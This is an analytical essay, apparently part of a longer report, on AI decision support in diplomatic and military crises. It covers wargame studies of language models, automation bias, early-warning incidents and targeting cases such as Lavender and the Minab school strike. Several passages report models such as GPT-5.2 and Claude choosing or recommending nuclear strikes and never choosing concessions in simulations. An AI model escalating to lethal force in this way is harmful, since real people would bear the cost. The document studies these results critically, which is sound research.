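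In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, tested leading models on 400 diplomatic crises. It found a systematic bias towards escalation and called AI "hawkish to a fault", according to fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*. But calling AI too hawkish requires a standard of comparison, and experts disagree about how forceful a government should be.

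In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers in crises that developed over many turns. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

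In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Eight of the available choices involved some kind of concession, but no model ever picked one, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the rival reduced its own level of force only 25% of the time.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the change. The script also encouraged aggression by giving one country an unpredictable, risk-tolerant leader and, in some scenarios, warning that the opportunity might not come again.

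The models predicted each other fairly well, but their predictions failed when they mattered most. In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a full nuclear strike and won. A minister who relied on such a forecast would have been most confident just before GPT-5.2 made that threat.

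Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models as advisers rather than as players. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the stakes. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose whether to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

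The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers. Across all models, 31% of answers advising North Korea recommended a nuclear threat or strike, compared with 10% of those advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate.

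The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, there is a 32% chance that only one of two officials who each ask it once will get that recommendation.

The researchers also repeated a small sample of the questions and let the models reject every listed option, which they did in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the topics, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The fixed list of options had hidden some of the more moderate advice the models could give.

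In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear choice in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised Alpha, an invented country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had none. A launch would destroy Beta and win the game at once, without retaliation. The scenario had three versions, in which Alpha was losing, level or already winning. Touchent ran every combination of model, language and version 30 times. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the model launched, in English and then in Japanese.

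| Model | Alpha losing | Level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |

Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. For the others, the language in which the model reasoned seemed to matter more than the language of the question. In the version where Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40% to 93% when Touchent told it to reason in English. When told to reason in Japanese about the same English question, it launched in 37% of runs. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned civilian lives or moral cost, which the prompt did not mention. A Claude model translated the prompts, which may have affected the results, but translation cannot explain the difference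 between two runs of the same English question.

### What the simulations support

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, used nuclear weapons in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games, and recommended using them in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. These figures do not measure quite the same thing, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one when answering a single question. None of them shows how willing the model is in general to use nuclear weapons.

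The studies consistently show that the AI's recommendation depends heavily on how someone asks for it. An aide who adds a deadline to a prompt may change the advice without meaning to. Staff should therefore ask the same question several times, in different words and perhaps in different languages, and show the minister how much the answers vary. They should not pick the language that produces the most cautious answers, because the choice between caution and force would then depend on a software setting that the minister may never see.

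The studies do not show that a model would start a real war, because nobody dies in a game and these games rewarded winning. Touchent told the model in its prompt that its leaders expected to win, then offered it a certain victory with no downside. A model that launched had arguably followed its instructions. Payne's models also played leaders, so their choices took effect at once, whereas a minister can reject a model's advice.

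People escalate in games as well. Human players in Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, ended up in a general nuclear war. None of the three studies from 2026 put the same scenarios to people, so we cannot tell from them whether models are more aggressive than the officials they would advise. No leader has used nuclear weapons since 1945, which suggests a restraint that Payne's models lacked. But Payne also points out that the record covers only about 80 years, and we may have been lucky.

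### Ordering force and going to war

Among the ministry's options, an order to fire on the battery scored the maximum on every count, so a named person must give it. AI can still check the order against the rules of engagement and confirm that it names the right target. But AI could mislead the minister by making one option easier to approve than the others. If the software has prepared a complete order for the option it ranks first, she can approve it immediately, whereas staff would need an hour to write an order for any other option. The software should prepare orders for every serious option, including withdrawal, or for none.

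A decision to go to war also requires a judgement about whether war is permissible. International law allows a state to use force in self-defence, but people argue about whether a threat is imminent and whether force is necessary and proportionate. Erskine identifies two ways decision-support systems could weaken these restraints. Leaders may come to feel that the system shares their responsibility, which she calls misplaced responsibility. They may also accept a prediction as if it settled whether force is permissible, which she calls predicted permissibility. For example, a report that puts the chance of an attack at 87% can lead them to treat going to war as a calculation rather than a judgement.

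Leaders have been wrongly certain without AI, as they were about Iraq's weapons in 2003. A stated probability might help, because "60%" conveys more doubt than a confident paragraph. But the figure helps only if the leader can find out where it came from and what would change it.

Experience may not correct the system either. Müller and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that advice to start a war was wrong, because nobody can know what would have happened without the war. This is true of the advice as a whole, but some of the factual claims in it can be checked. If the system reported that forty launchers were ready to fire, investigators may later be able to count them. Staff should keep such claims separate from the recommendation so that they can check at least part of the advice.

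Jenny Davis, another contributor to Erskine's collection, wants experts in the loop, meaning senior officers and intelligence specialists rather than technicians who understand only the software. Her proposal is sensible, but appointing a reviewer can create false confidence. Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at two American war colleges for the same project and found that human oversight was among the features that affected their trust in AI. If officers trust an AI system more because it has a human reviewer, even one who does little, they may check its advice less carefully themselves.

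The leader should decide whether to go to war, together with the legislature where the constitution requires it. They should see the evidence that an attack is imminent, and the strongest case that it is not, before they see any recommendation.

### Escalation that nobody chose

Two governments can end up in a fight that neither decided to start. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who also contributed to Erskine's collection, warns that two AI systems may interact in ways their makers did not intend. Each may still behave as intended when engineers test it alone. She suggests that close allies test their systems against one another, but nobody can do this with a rival's secret software.

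A rival can also mistake a machine's action for a deliberate message. Lin imagines an AI system that has no connection to nuclear weapons but has authority to attack satellites that help an enemy aim conventional weapons. If the enemy also uses those satellites for its nuclear forces, it may conclude that a nuclear attack has begun, and the system would then have started a nuclear crisis.

Payne built this problem into his games. Now and then the software replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player learned that it was an accident. Such accidents happened in 86% of the games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of an accident. In one of those two accidents, GPT-5.2 had ordered nuclear strikes it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. A real government could tell its rival that a strike was an accident, but the rival would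 have good reason to doubt it.

Automated defences speed up escalation. In a hypothetical case, a frigate's captain has heard that drones may attack, and the commander of a battery has set his system to return fire automatically if a ship shoots.

| Time | What happens | Who on the frigate can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The captain sets the ship's air defence to fire automatically at incoming missiles | The captain, with time to think |
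| 14:20:00 | One of the neighbour's surveillance drones fails and dives towards the ship | The captain, if he notices |
| 14:20:06 | The software labels the drone a missile and starts an eight-second countdown | The captain, by cancelling: **the last point** |
| 14:20:14 | The frigate fires an interceptor | Nobody |
| 14:20:17 | The battery's software detects the launch and fires two missiles at the frigate | Nobody |
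| 14:21:00 | One missile hits the ship and kills eleven sailors | Nobody |

At 14:35 each leader receives a briefing that the other side attacked first. Both briefings accurately describe what the sensors recorded. The leaders can still choose not to retaliate, but they now have to explain that choice to the sailors' families or to an angry public.

The captain could have stopped the exchange until the countdown ended at 14:20:14, but he would have had eight seconds to decide that the software was wrong, and if he was mistaken his crew would die. His last chance for real judgement came in the twenty minutes before the drone failed, when he could have moved the ship or narrowed the conditions for automatic fire. The battery's commander could have changed his own settings at any time up to the frigate's first shot.

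Such errors are more likely in a crisis because the two sides meet more often. Suppose the frigate's software mistakes one harmless approach in 1,000 for an attack. If the fleet meets 40 drones, aircraft and boats a day, the chance of at least one wrong shot in ten days is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. This assumes the errors are independent, but a fault that affects one type of drone could produce several on the same afternoon.

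The two automatic settings should be treated differently. The frigate's system fires at something that will hit the ship within seconds and, if it is a missile or drone, has nobody on board, while the battery's system fires at a ship full of people. A sensible rule would allow automatic fire against incoming uncrewed objects and require a person to approve any shot at a crewed target. Under that rule, the exchange ends with a lost drone and an apology. However, a battery that waits for approval may not survive to fire. Its commander can reduce that risk by spreading out the launchers so that some would survive an attack.

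### How AI could make crises safer

People make serious mistakes in crises, and AI might prevent some of them. Frightened leaders tend to fix on one explanation and a few familiar plans, and their staff may be too tired or too deferential to object. A well-designed system could keep suggesting other explanations, even late at night. It could remind a leader that the troop movements she fears also took place during last year's exercise. A government can also use it before a crisis to rehearse more scenarios than any minister would have time for.

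Wheeler and Holmes believe that AI could help leaders see their rival's fear. They apply the idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis and to Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials feared might be cover for an attack. AI that searched for signs of Soviet fear might have alerted Western leaders sooner. These are thought experiments, and Payne's results only partly support them. In one game Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated, but in another it escalated sharply even though it had identified a dangerous spiral.

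Better warning could reduce the pressure to shoot first. A country that expects to lose its nuclear missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to launch them early, but it can wait if it trusts some of them to survive. Benjamin Zala, also writing for Erskine's project, suggests that AI could increase this confidence by detecting unusual activity that might threaten those forces. But Lin notes that AI combined with better sensors might also find an enemy's submarines, whose missiles are supposed to survive because nobody can locate them. Technical progress that reassures the country that owns it could therefore also alarm its rival.

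Machines would not necessarily panic less than people. They do not get tired, but a deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Fear can also be useful. Payne thinks it helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and Lin doubts that people who feel no horror at nuclear war should make decisions about it.

AI is most likely to calm a crisis when it gives leaders more time or more choices. If analysis that took an hour now takes five minutes, a leader has 55 more minutes to consult allies and phone her rival, unless the armed forces use that time to act sooner.

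### Why a person at the launch decision is not enough

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Lin shows how a government could honour such a promise and still leave its leader with little control. He describes a chain in which AI processes the satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way and sends the leader a confident recommendation. The leader makes the final decision, but all her information about the situation comes from the system. If the 1979 training tape entered that chain, she would see consistent evidence of an attack, a forecast of heavy losses if she waited, and a list of ways to retaliate, and rejecting the recommendation would look reckless.

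A leader reviewing an AI's advice on escalation needs independent evidence, so people must also make decisions at each earlier stage. An officer should check the warning against the original sensor data, an analyst should write a separate assessment of the rival's intent, and a commander should add options that the AI left out. Each should be able to reach the leader directly, because a staff summary could omit their doubts. In the shortest emergencies there may not be time for all of this, but a government can still decide in advance what an AI warning is allowed to trigger.

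Lin lists conditions that make AI less risky in nuclear work, such as low stakes, time for human review, a clear way to tell whether the output is right, and a way to limit the damage if it is wrong. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions, while recommending a response to an apparent attack meets almost none.

The danger also depends on a country's weapons. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so a country that has them may feel it must launch on warning, before the incoming weapons arrive. A false alarm from AI is far more dangerous for that country than for one that can survive an attack and retaliate later. Changing the weapons may therefore strengthen human control more than adding another person to the approval chain, though it would be slow and expensive.

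Zala proposes a less demanding limit, restricting what governments use AI-assisted warnings for. He would favour tasks such as working out how to evade an attack. Evasion does little harm if the alarm is false, while a counter-attack could start the war that the warning was supposed to prevent. The frigate's captain could reasonably move his ship out of range after a software warning that the battery was about to fire, but he would need better evidence before firing on the battery.

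## Protecting judgement when time is short

The frigate's captain had eight seconds to cancel the countdown because his software had reported an incoming missile, and nobody could have given him more time once the drone dived. The deputy minister had twenty minutes because the memo reached her at twenty to seven. The ministry could easily have given her more time, since the asset freeze could have waited until morning.

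In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish between imposed and created time pressure in military advice. Time pressure is imposed when the situation sets the deadline, as a missile in flight does, and created when the organisation sets it, for example by running software that nominates targets faster than its staff can check them.

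An official can tell which kind of pressure she faces by asking what would happen if the decision took a day longer. The pressure is imposed if the ship would sink, and created if the only result would be a longer backlog or an annoyed superior. Many cases are mixed. A militant commander may be due to leave a building at noon, but an office that opens his file at ten to twelve has created most of the time pressure itself. Organisations also have a motive to describe created pressure as imposed, because they can't be blamed for deadlines set by outside events.

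### From a missile launch to an order

A nuclear warning sets the hardest deadline. Amoroso and colleagues put the usual time from launch to impact at under 30 minutes. No government publishes a full schedule for what happens in between, so the American figures below are estimates. Most come from Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades. The figure for the president's decision time comes from Ronald Reagan's memoir, *An American Life* (1990), in which he complained about how short it was.

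| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines | 1 minute |
| Warning crews judge whether the alarm is genuine | 3 minutes |
| Officers brief the president on the options | As little as 30 seconds |
| The president decides | 6 minutes |
| Crews authenticate the order and fire land-based missiles | 5 minutes |

These steps take about fifteen and a half minutes. Officers must also find the president, connect the advisers and perhaps move everyone to safety, which uses up much of the remaining time. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in ten to fifteen minutes, before the steps in the table were complete.

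Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster analysis would leave leaders more time. Amoroso and colleagues reply that somebody then has to check the result, because even a very accurate system can be wrong in a particular case and may make errors that no human observer would. If AI cut the crews' three minutes to ten seconds but the president's advisers then spent four minutes checking the result, the president would have 70 seconds less than before.

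That reply is strongest when the check has to wait for the software's answer. Crews could instead examine the raw data while the software runs, in which case the software might add no delay. But ground radar cannot confirm a launch until the missiles rise above its horizon, and faster software does not make that happen sooner. A government should therefore include the time needed for independent confirmation when it calculates how much time the software saves.

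### What people did with only minutes

In four incidents from before the current wave of AI, people judged automated warnings in a hurry. The incidents do not all support the same conclusion.

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He knew that the system was new, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and that his training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a first strike. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had registered on the satellites as the heat of rocket engines.

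Petrov could doubt the computer because he knew things it did not take into account, but he later said he had been only about half sure. A small attack meant to cripple Soviet command would have looked much the same, and his reasoning would then have been wrong. It would be unwise to build a warning system that depends on having someone like him on duty.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from the Iranian coast. The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew told him that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, which was climbing normally, and the ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board.

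The ship's computer had recorded the airliner's climb correctly. The US Navy's investigation concluded that stress and fixation on the expected attack had probably led men in the control room to distort what they read. The large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare changing numbers on a small screen. A system that announced "climbing" might have saved the airliner. The crew would have made a better decision if they had relied more on the computer's data and less on what they expected to see.

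In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and a narrower definition based on Iraq's weapons might have excluded the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

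Ten days later, another Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, meaning only to prepare the weapon, but the battery fired.

Petrov and the Patriot crews were given wrong data, while the Vincennes crew had correct data and misread it. A rule to always distrust the computer would have helped Petrov and the Patriot crews but done harm on the Vincennes. They all needed a second source that did not share the first one's faults. Petrov was waiting for ground radar, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been cut off from anyone who could have told them a friendly jet was returning.

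### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. Linda Skitka and colleagues measured the second kind of mistake in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simple flight simulation. When an automated aid failed to report an event, students who had the aid noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

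Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested the first kind in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), with 558 participants in two experiments. Each participant briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave a random opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

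Changing one's mind was not necessarily foolish. Suppose a participant knows that she is right 70% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, the chance that the robot is the one who is right is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

so she should switch. Her mistake lies in the 80%, for which she had no evidence. An official who has never seen her software's error rate is in the same position, and telling her to think harder about each case will not supply the number.

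In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined who is most likely to over-rely on AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some participants received a suggestion from a human analyst and others from an AI, with varying descriptions of how well it had performed in testing, and they could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Giving ministry staff a one-day introduction to AI may therefore increase over-reliance. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and trained officers might behave differently.

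The more recent experiments on advice under time limits come from medicine. For *Automation Bias in AI-assisted Medical Decision-making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on the AI when it was wrong, making their errors larger.

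Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases. Half received AI advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their average diagnostic score was 73%, against 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound. Because every doctor had the same time limit, the trial cannot show how much the limit contributed to the lower score. It does show that some training and more than twelve minutes per case were not enough to protect the doctors from bad advice.

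Both medical studies were small, and none of these experiments tested officials on a real target list. The evidence that people follow wrong advice is fairly strong, but the evidence that a short deadline makes them do it more often is weaker than most writing on the subject suggests. The clearest harm from a deadline is that it leaves people no time to look at the original material.

### The allegations about Lavender

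The best-known claims about created time pressure concern Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. According to Amoroso and colleagues, one officer described the human reviewer as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The magazines also reported that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

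The Israeli military denied this, telling *The Guardian* that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described the system as a database that helps analysts compare sources of intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently under its rules and international law.

These accounts contradict each other on whether anyone reviewed the files properly. Records of how long reviewers kept each file open would do much to settle this, but the military has not published any. Amoroso and colleagues write that the 10% error rate "is known", but the figure comes from the same anonymous reporting as the rest and remains an allegation.

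The pace of target production is better established, though the evidence concerns the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said publicly in 2023 that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine now produced 100 a day. Producing targets quickly does not break any law. But an anonymous source in the targeting division said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated, and compared the work to a factory. If that is true, the shortage of time came from how commanders measured success, since a reviewer who spent an hour on a doubtful file would have looked unproductive.

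### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The most detailed account of the decision is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

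The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off and had its own entrances, and a football pitch and play markings were visible a year later. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, fed into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources for commanders.

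The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said that striking so many targets left less time to settle the target list, and that Maven did in minutes much of the preparation that had once taken staff hours. Some personnel at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected the software to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

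That expectation leads to the kind of lapse Skitka measured, in which people who believe a machine is checking for a problem stop looking for it themselves. In this case, the officials could not explain why anyone had believed the machine was checking.

Fewer people were also available to review targets. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of their staff reviewed the site. At an hour per target and eight hours a day, the one remaining specialist would have needed about six months to review the first day's 1,000 targets, compared with two and a half weeks for the original team of ten. The Los Angeles Times adds that such a review was routine but not compulsory, and might not have caught the error.

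The official findings so far come from outside the United States. In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. The mission also concluded that the United States had failed to verify the target and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission's reported findings on the strike do not mention AI.

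The Pentagon's own report on the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for months, but officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both chambers would require its release. Until the report is released, the claim that people relied too heavily on AI rests on what unnamed investigators told reporters.

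Stronger claims have less support. In April, *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) said it appeared "increasingly certain" that Anthropic's model Claude, working within Maven, had identified the school as a target. Later accounts from the investigation do not confirm this and trace the error to an old entry in a military database. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people kept the final decision about what to attack, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing reported so far shows an AI choosing the school by itself.

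The United States seems to have created most of the time pressure at Minab. It chose the date of its attack, and the target was a building that had stood for years. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a reason to strike many targets at once but not to start checking them late. However, the UN mission reports that the United States believed a senior commander was at the site. If so, some of the urgency may have been real, but planners would still have needed to find out what the building was.

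More time alone might not have saved the school, because a reviewer who spent 45 minutes rereading the same database entry would have found nothing wrong with it. If told to open a recent satellite image, the reviewer could have seen the football pitch in a few minutes. Rules about review time therefore need to specify what the reviewer must look at. Software can help. A person familiar with Palantir's work told the Los Angeles Times that the company has since added a tool to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence and has already caught some.

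### A queue of 100 nominations

Created pressure builds up when software nominates targets faster than people can review them. Suppose a targeting office's software nominates 100 targets a day, and two reviewers work ten hours each. Together they have 1,200 minutes, or 12 minutes for each nomination. If a sound review takes 45 minutes, they can complete only 26 a day. The backlog grows by 74 a day and reaches 518 after a week.

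The office can hire more reviewers, accept fewer nominations, or shorten the reviews and treat them as equally reliable. To compare these options, suppose that one nomination in ten is wrong, and that reviewers catch 90% of wrong nominations in a 45-minute review but only 40% in a 12-minute review.

| Choice | Reviewers | Nominations reviewed a day | Wrong ones approved a day | Sound ones left unreviewed a day |
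|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything in 12 minutes | 2 | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| Review only 26, properly | 2 | 26 | About 0.3 | About 67 |
| Hire enough staff for proper reviews | 8 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

Over 30 days, the two reviewers approve 180 wrong targets if they hurry and about eight if they take the time they need. But the slower method's drawback is easier to see, because a commander will notice 67 sound targets that nobody has reviewed, while the six wrong ones approved each day are signed and look like all the others. Without some outside check, the office will tend to drift towards the 12-minute review.

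Eight reviewers would barely be enough. Each can finish 13 reviews in ten hours, or 104 between them, so a day with 120 nominations would leave a backlog that takes several ordinary days to clear. Reviewers also get worse as the day goes on. A careful office would hire ten or more, or set the software to produce fewer nominations.

If the office reviews only 26 nominations, somebody must choose which ones. Using the software's ranking to choose would let the software control what the reviewers see, much as the ministry's filter controlled what reached the deputy minister. A commander should set the priorities, such as launchers that are about to fire, and reviewers should take a few nominations at random from the rest to check what the ranking misses.

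### What each remedy costs

The right remedy for time pressure depends on its source. Limiting the number of nominations can reduce a backlog, and a hotline to the rival's capital can help when a missile is in flight, but neither remedy works for the other problem.

| Remedy | Pressure it relieves | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on nominations | Created | Some genuine targets go unexamined | Commanders lift the cap when a crisis starts |
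| Minimum review time | Created | Fewer decisions a day | Reviewers leave the file open and do something else |
| Second reviewer | Created | Twice the staff time | The second signs because the first did |
| No action without approval | Both | A real threat may get through | In self-defence, waiting can kill the crew |
| Rules agreed in advance | Both | Work before the crisis | The case is one that nobody foresaw |
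| Automatic defence within narrow limits | Imposed | Nobody can stop some of the errors | The software misidentifies what it fires at |
| Hotline | Imposed | Little money, but it needs the rival's cooperation | The rival does not answer, or lies |
| Forces that can survive an attack | Imposed | Large sums and many years | The rival sees them as a threat |

A targeting or sanctions office should introduce the cap first, because the other measures against created pressure depend on it. Without a cap, a minimum review time only lengthens the queue, and a second reviewer lengthens it further. With two people on each file, the invented office would complete 13 reviews a day instead of 26, unless it doubled its reviewers from eight to 16. A second reviewer is worth the added time or staff only if she sees the evidence before her colleague's answer.

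The office also has to stop rewarding approvals. If promotion depends on the number of targets approved, reviewers will find a way around any minimum review time. Amoroso and colleagues add that subordinates copy the habits of senior staff, so a director who approves files without proper scrutiny will undo a good written rule. They recommend software that deliberately slows down when someone must make a serious judgement. This is sensible, but the delays need protection from later commanders who find them irritating and want to remove them.

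If inaction is the default, a nomination expires when nobody has reviewed it by the end of the day, so software that produces nominations faster than people can review them does not cause more action. This is nearly always the right default for sanctions and planned strikes, since the target can go back in the queue the next day. It suits self-defence less well, because a captain who does nothing may lose his ship. He needs a fallback that protects the crew and does little harm if the alarm is false, such as turning away or jamming an incoming missile's guidance.

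Hotlines are cheap, and leaders have learned their value from crises. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, one of Khrushchev's most important messages took about twelve hours to reach Washington in readable form, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

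Forces that can survive an attack give a government longer to decide. If it can still retaliate a day later, it does not have to decide in six minutes. Part of the time pressure that seems imposed from outside therefore comes from decisions about weapons that people made years earlier.

### When deciding beforehand is the more human choice

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that relying on a person to approve each action as it happens as the means of human control gives a false sense of security and can add to the burden on someone already under stress. Her example is F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The computer holds the right angle, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to stay out of the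 loop and watch closely.

A catapult launch is an easy case for delegation because the physics is much the same every time and everybody wants the same result. Engineers can test the computer on thousands of launches. Nobody can test a targeting system that way against an enemy who hides among civilians, so the example supports delegating some tasks but is weak evidence about others. But it shows that people can exercise control by deciding when a machine should act without them.

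In the twenty minutes before the drone failed, the frigate's captain could ask which aircraft use the area, how much risk his crew should bear and what would happen if the software made a mistake. A rule he thought through and set during that time would express his judgement better than a decision he made in fright after the failure.

Setting the rule beforehand preserves more human judgement when all five of these conditions hold. First, the person would otherwise have too little time to form a reason. Second, the rule covers a narrow class of objects that the software can reliably recognise. Third, engineers have tested the rule in conditions like the present ones. Fourth, a mistake would destroy equipment rather than kill people. Fifth, the person who sets the rule knows the local situation and can switch the system off.

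The second of these can easily fail. A rule that allows automatic fire only at uncrewed objects would not have protected the Tornado's crew, because the software had classified their jet as a missile. Before a commander relies on such a rule, he should know how often the software mistakes crewed aircraft for uncrewed objects, and he should narrow its definition of uncrewed objects to the weapons his enemy has. If nobody can give him that error rate, he should leave the system on manual and accept some extra risk to his own crew, or move the ship.

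People can also delegate decisions to other people in advance. Each new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack destroys the government. The prime minister can take days to write them and can consult anyone, but must write them without knowing who will attack or why. The commander who opens one may know little more.

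Because of that drawback, instructions written in advance should expire when the situation they were written for ends. The captain's automatic setting made sense while he expected a drone attack. It should switch itself off after a few hours unless he renews it, because by evening the warning may no longer apply and the next aircraft to fly low over the ship may be carrying passengers.

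## Keeping the tradeoff visible in an AI recommendation

More time would have helped the deputy minister only if her memo had shown her the tradeoff weight behind its ranking.

### How a value choice disappears

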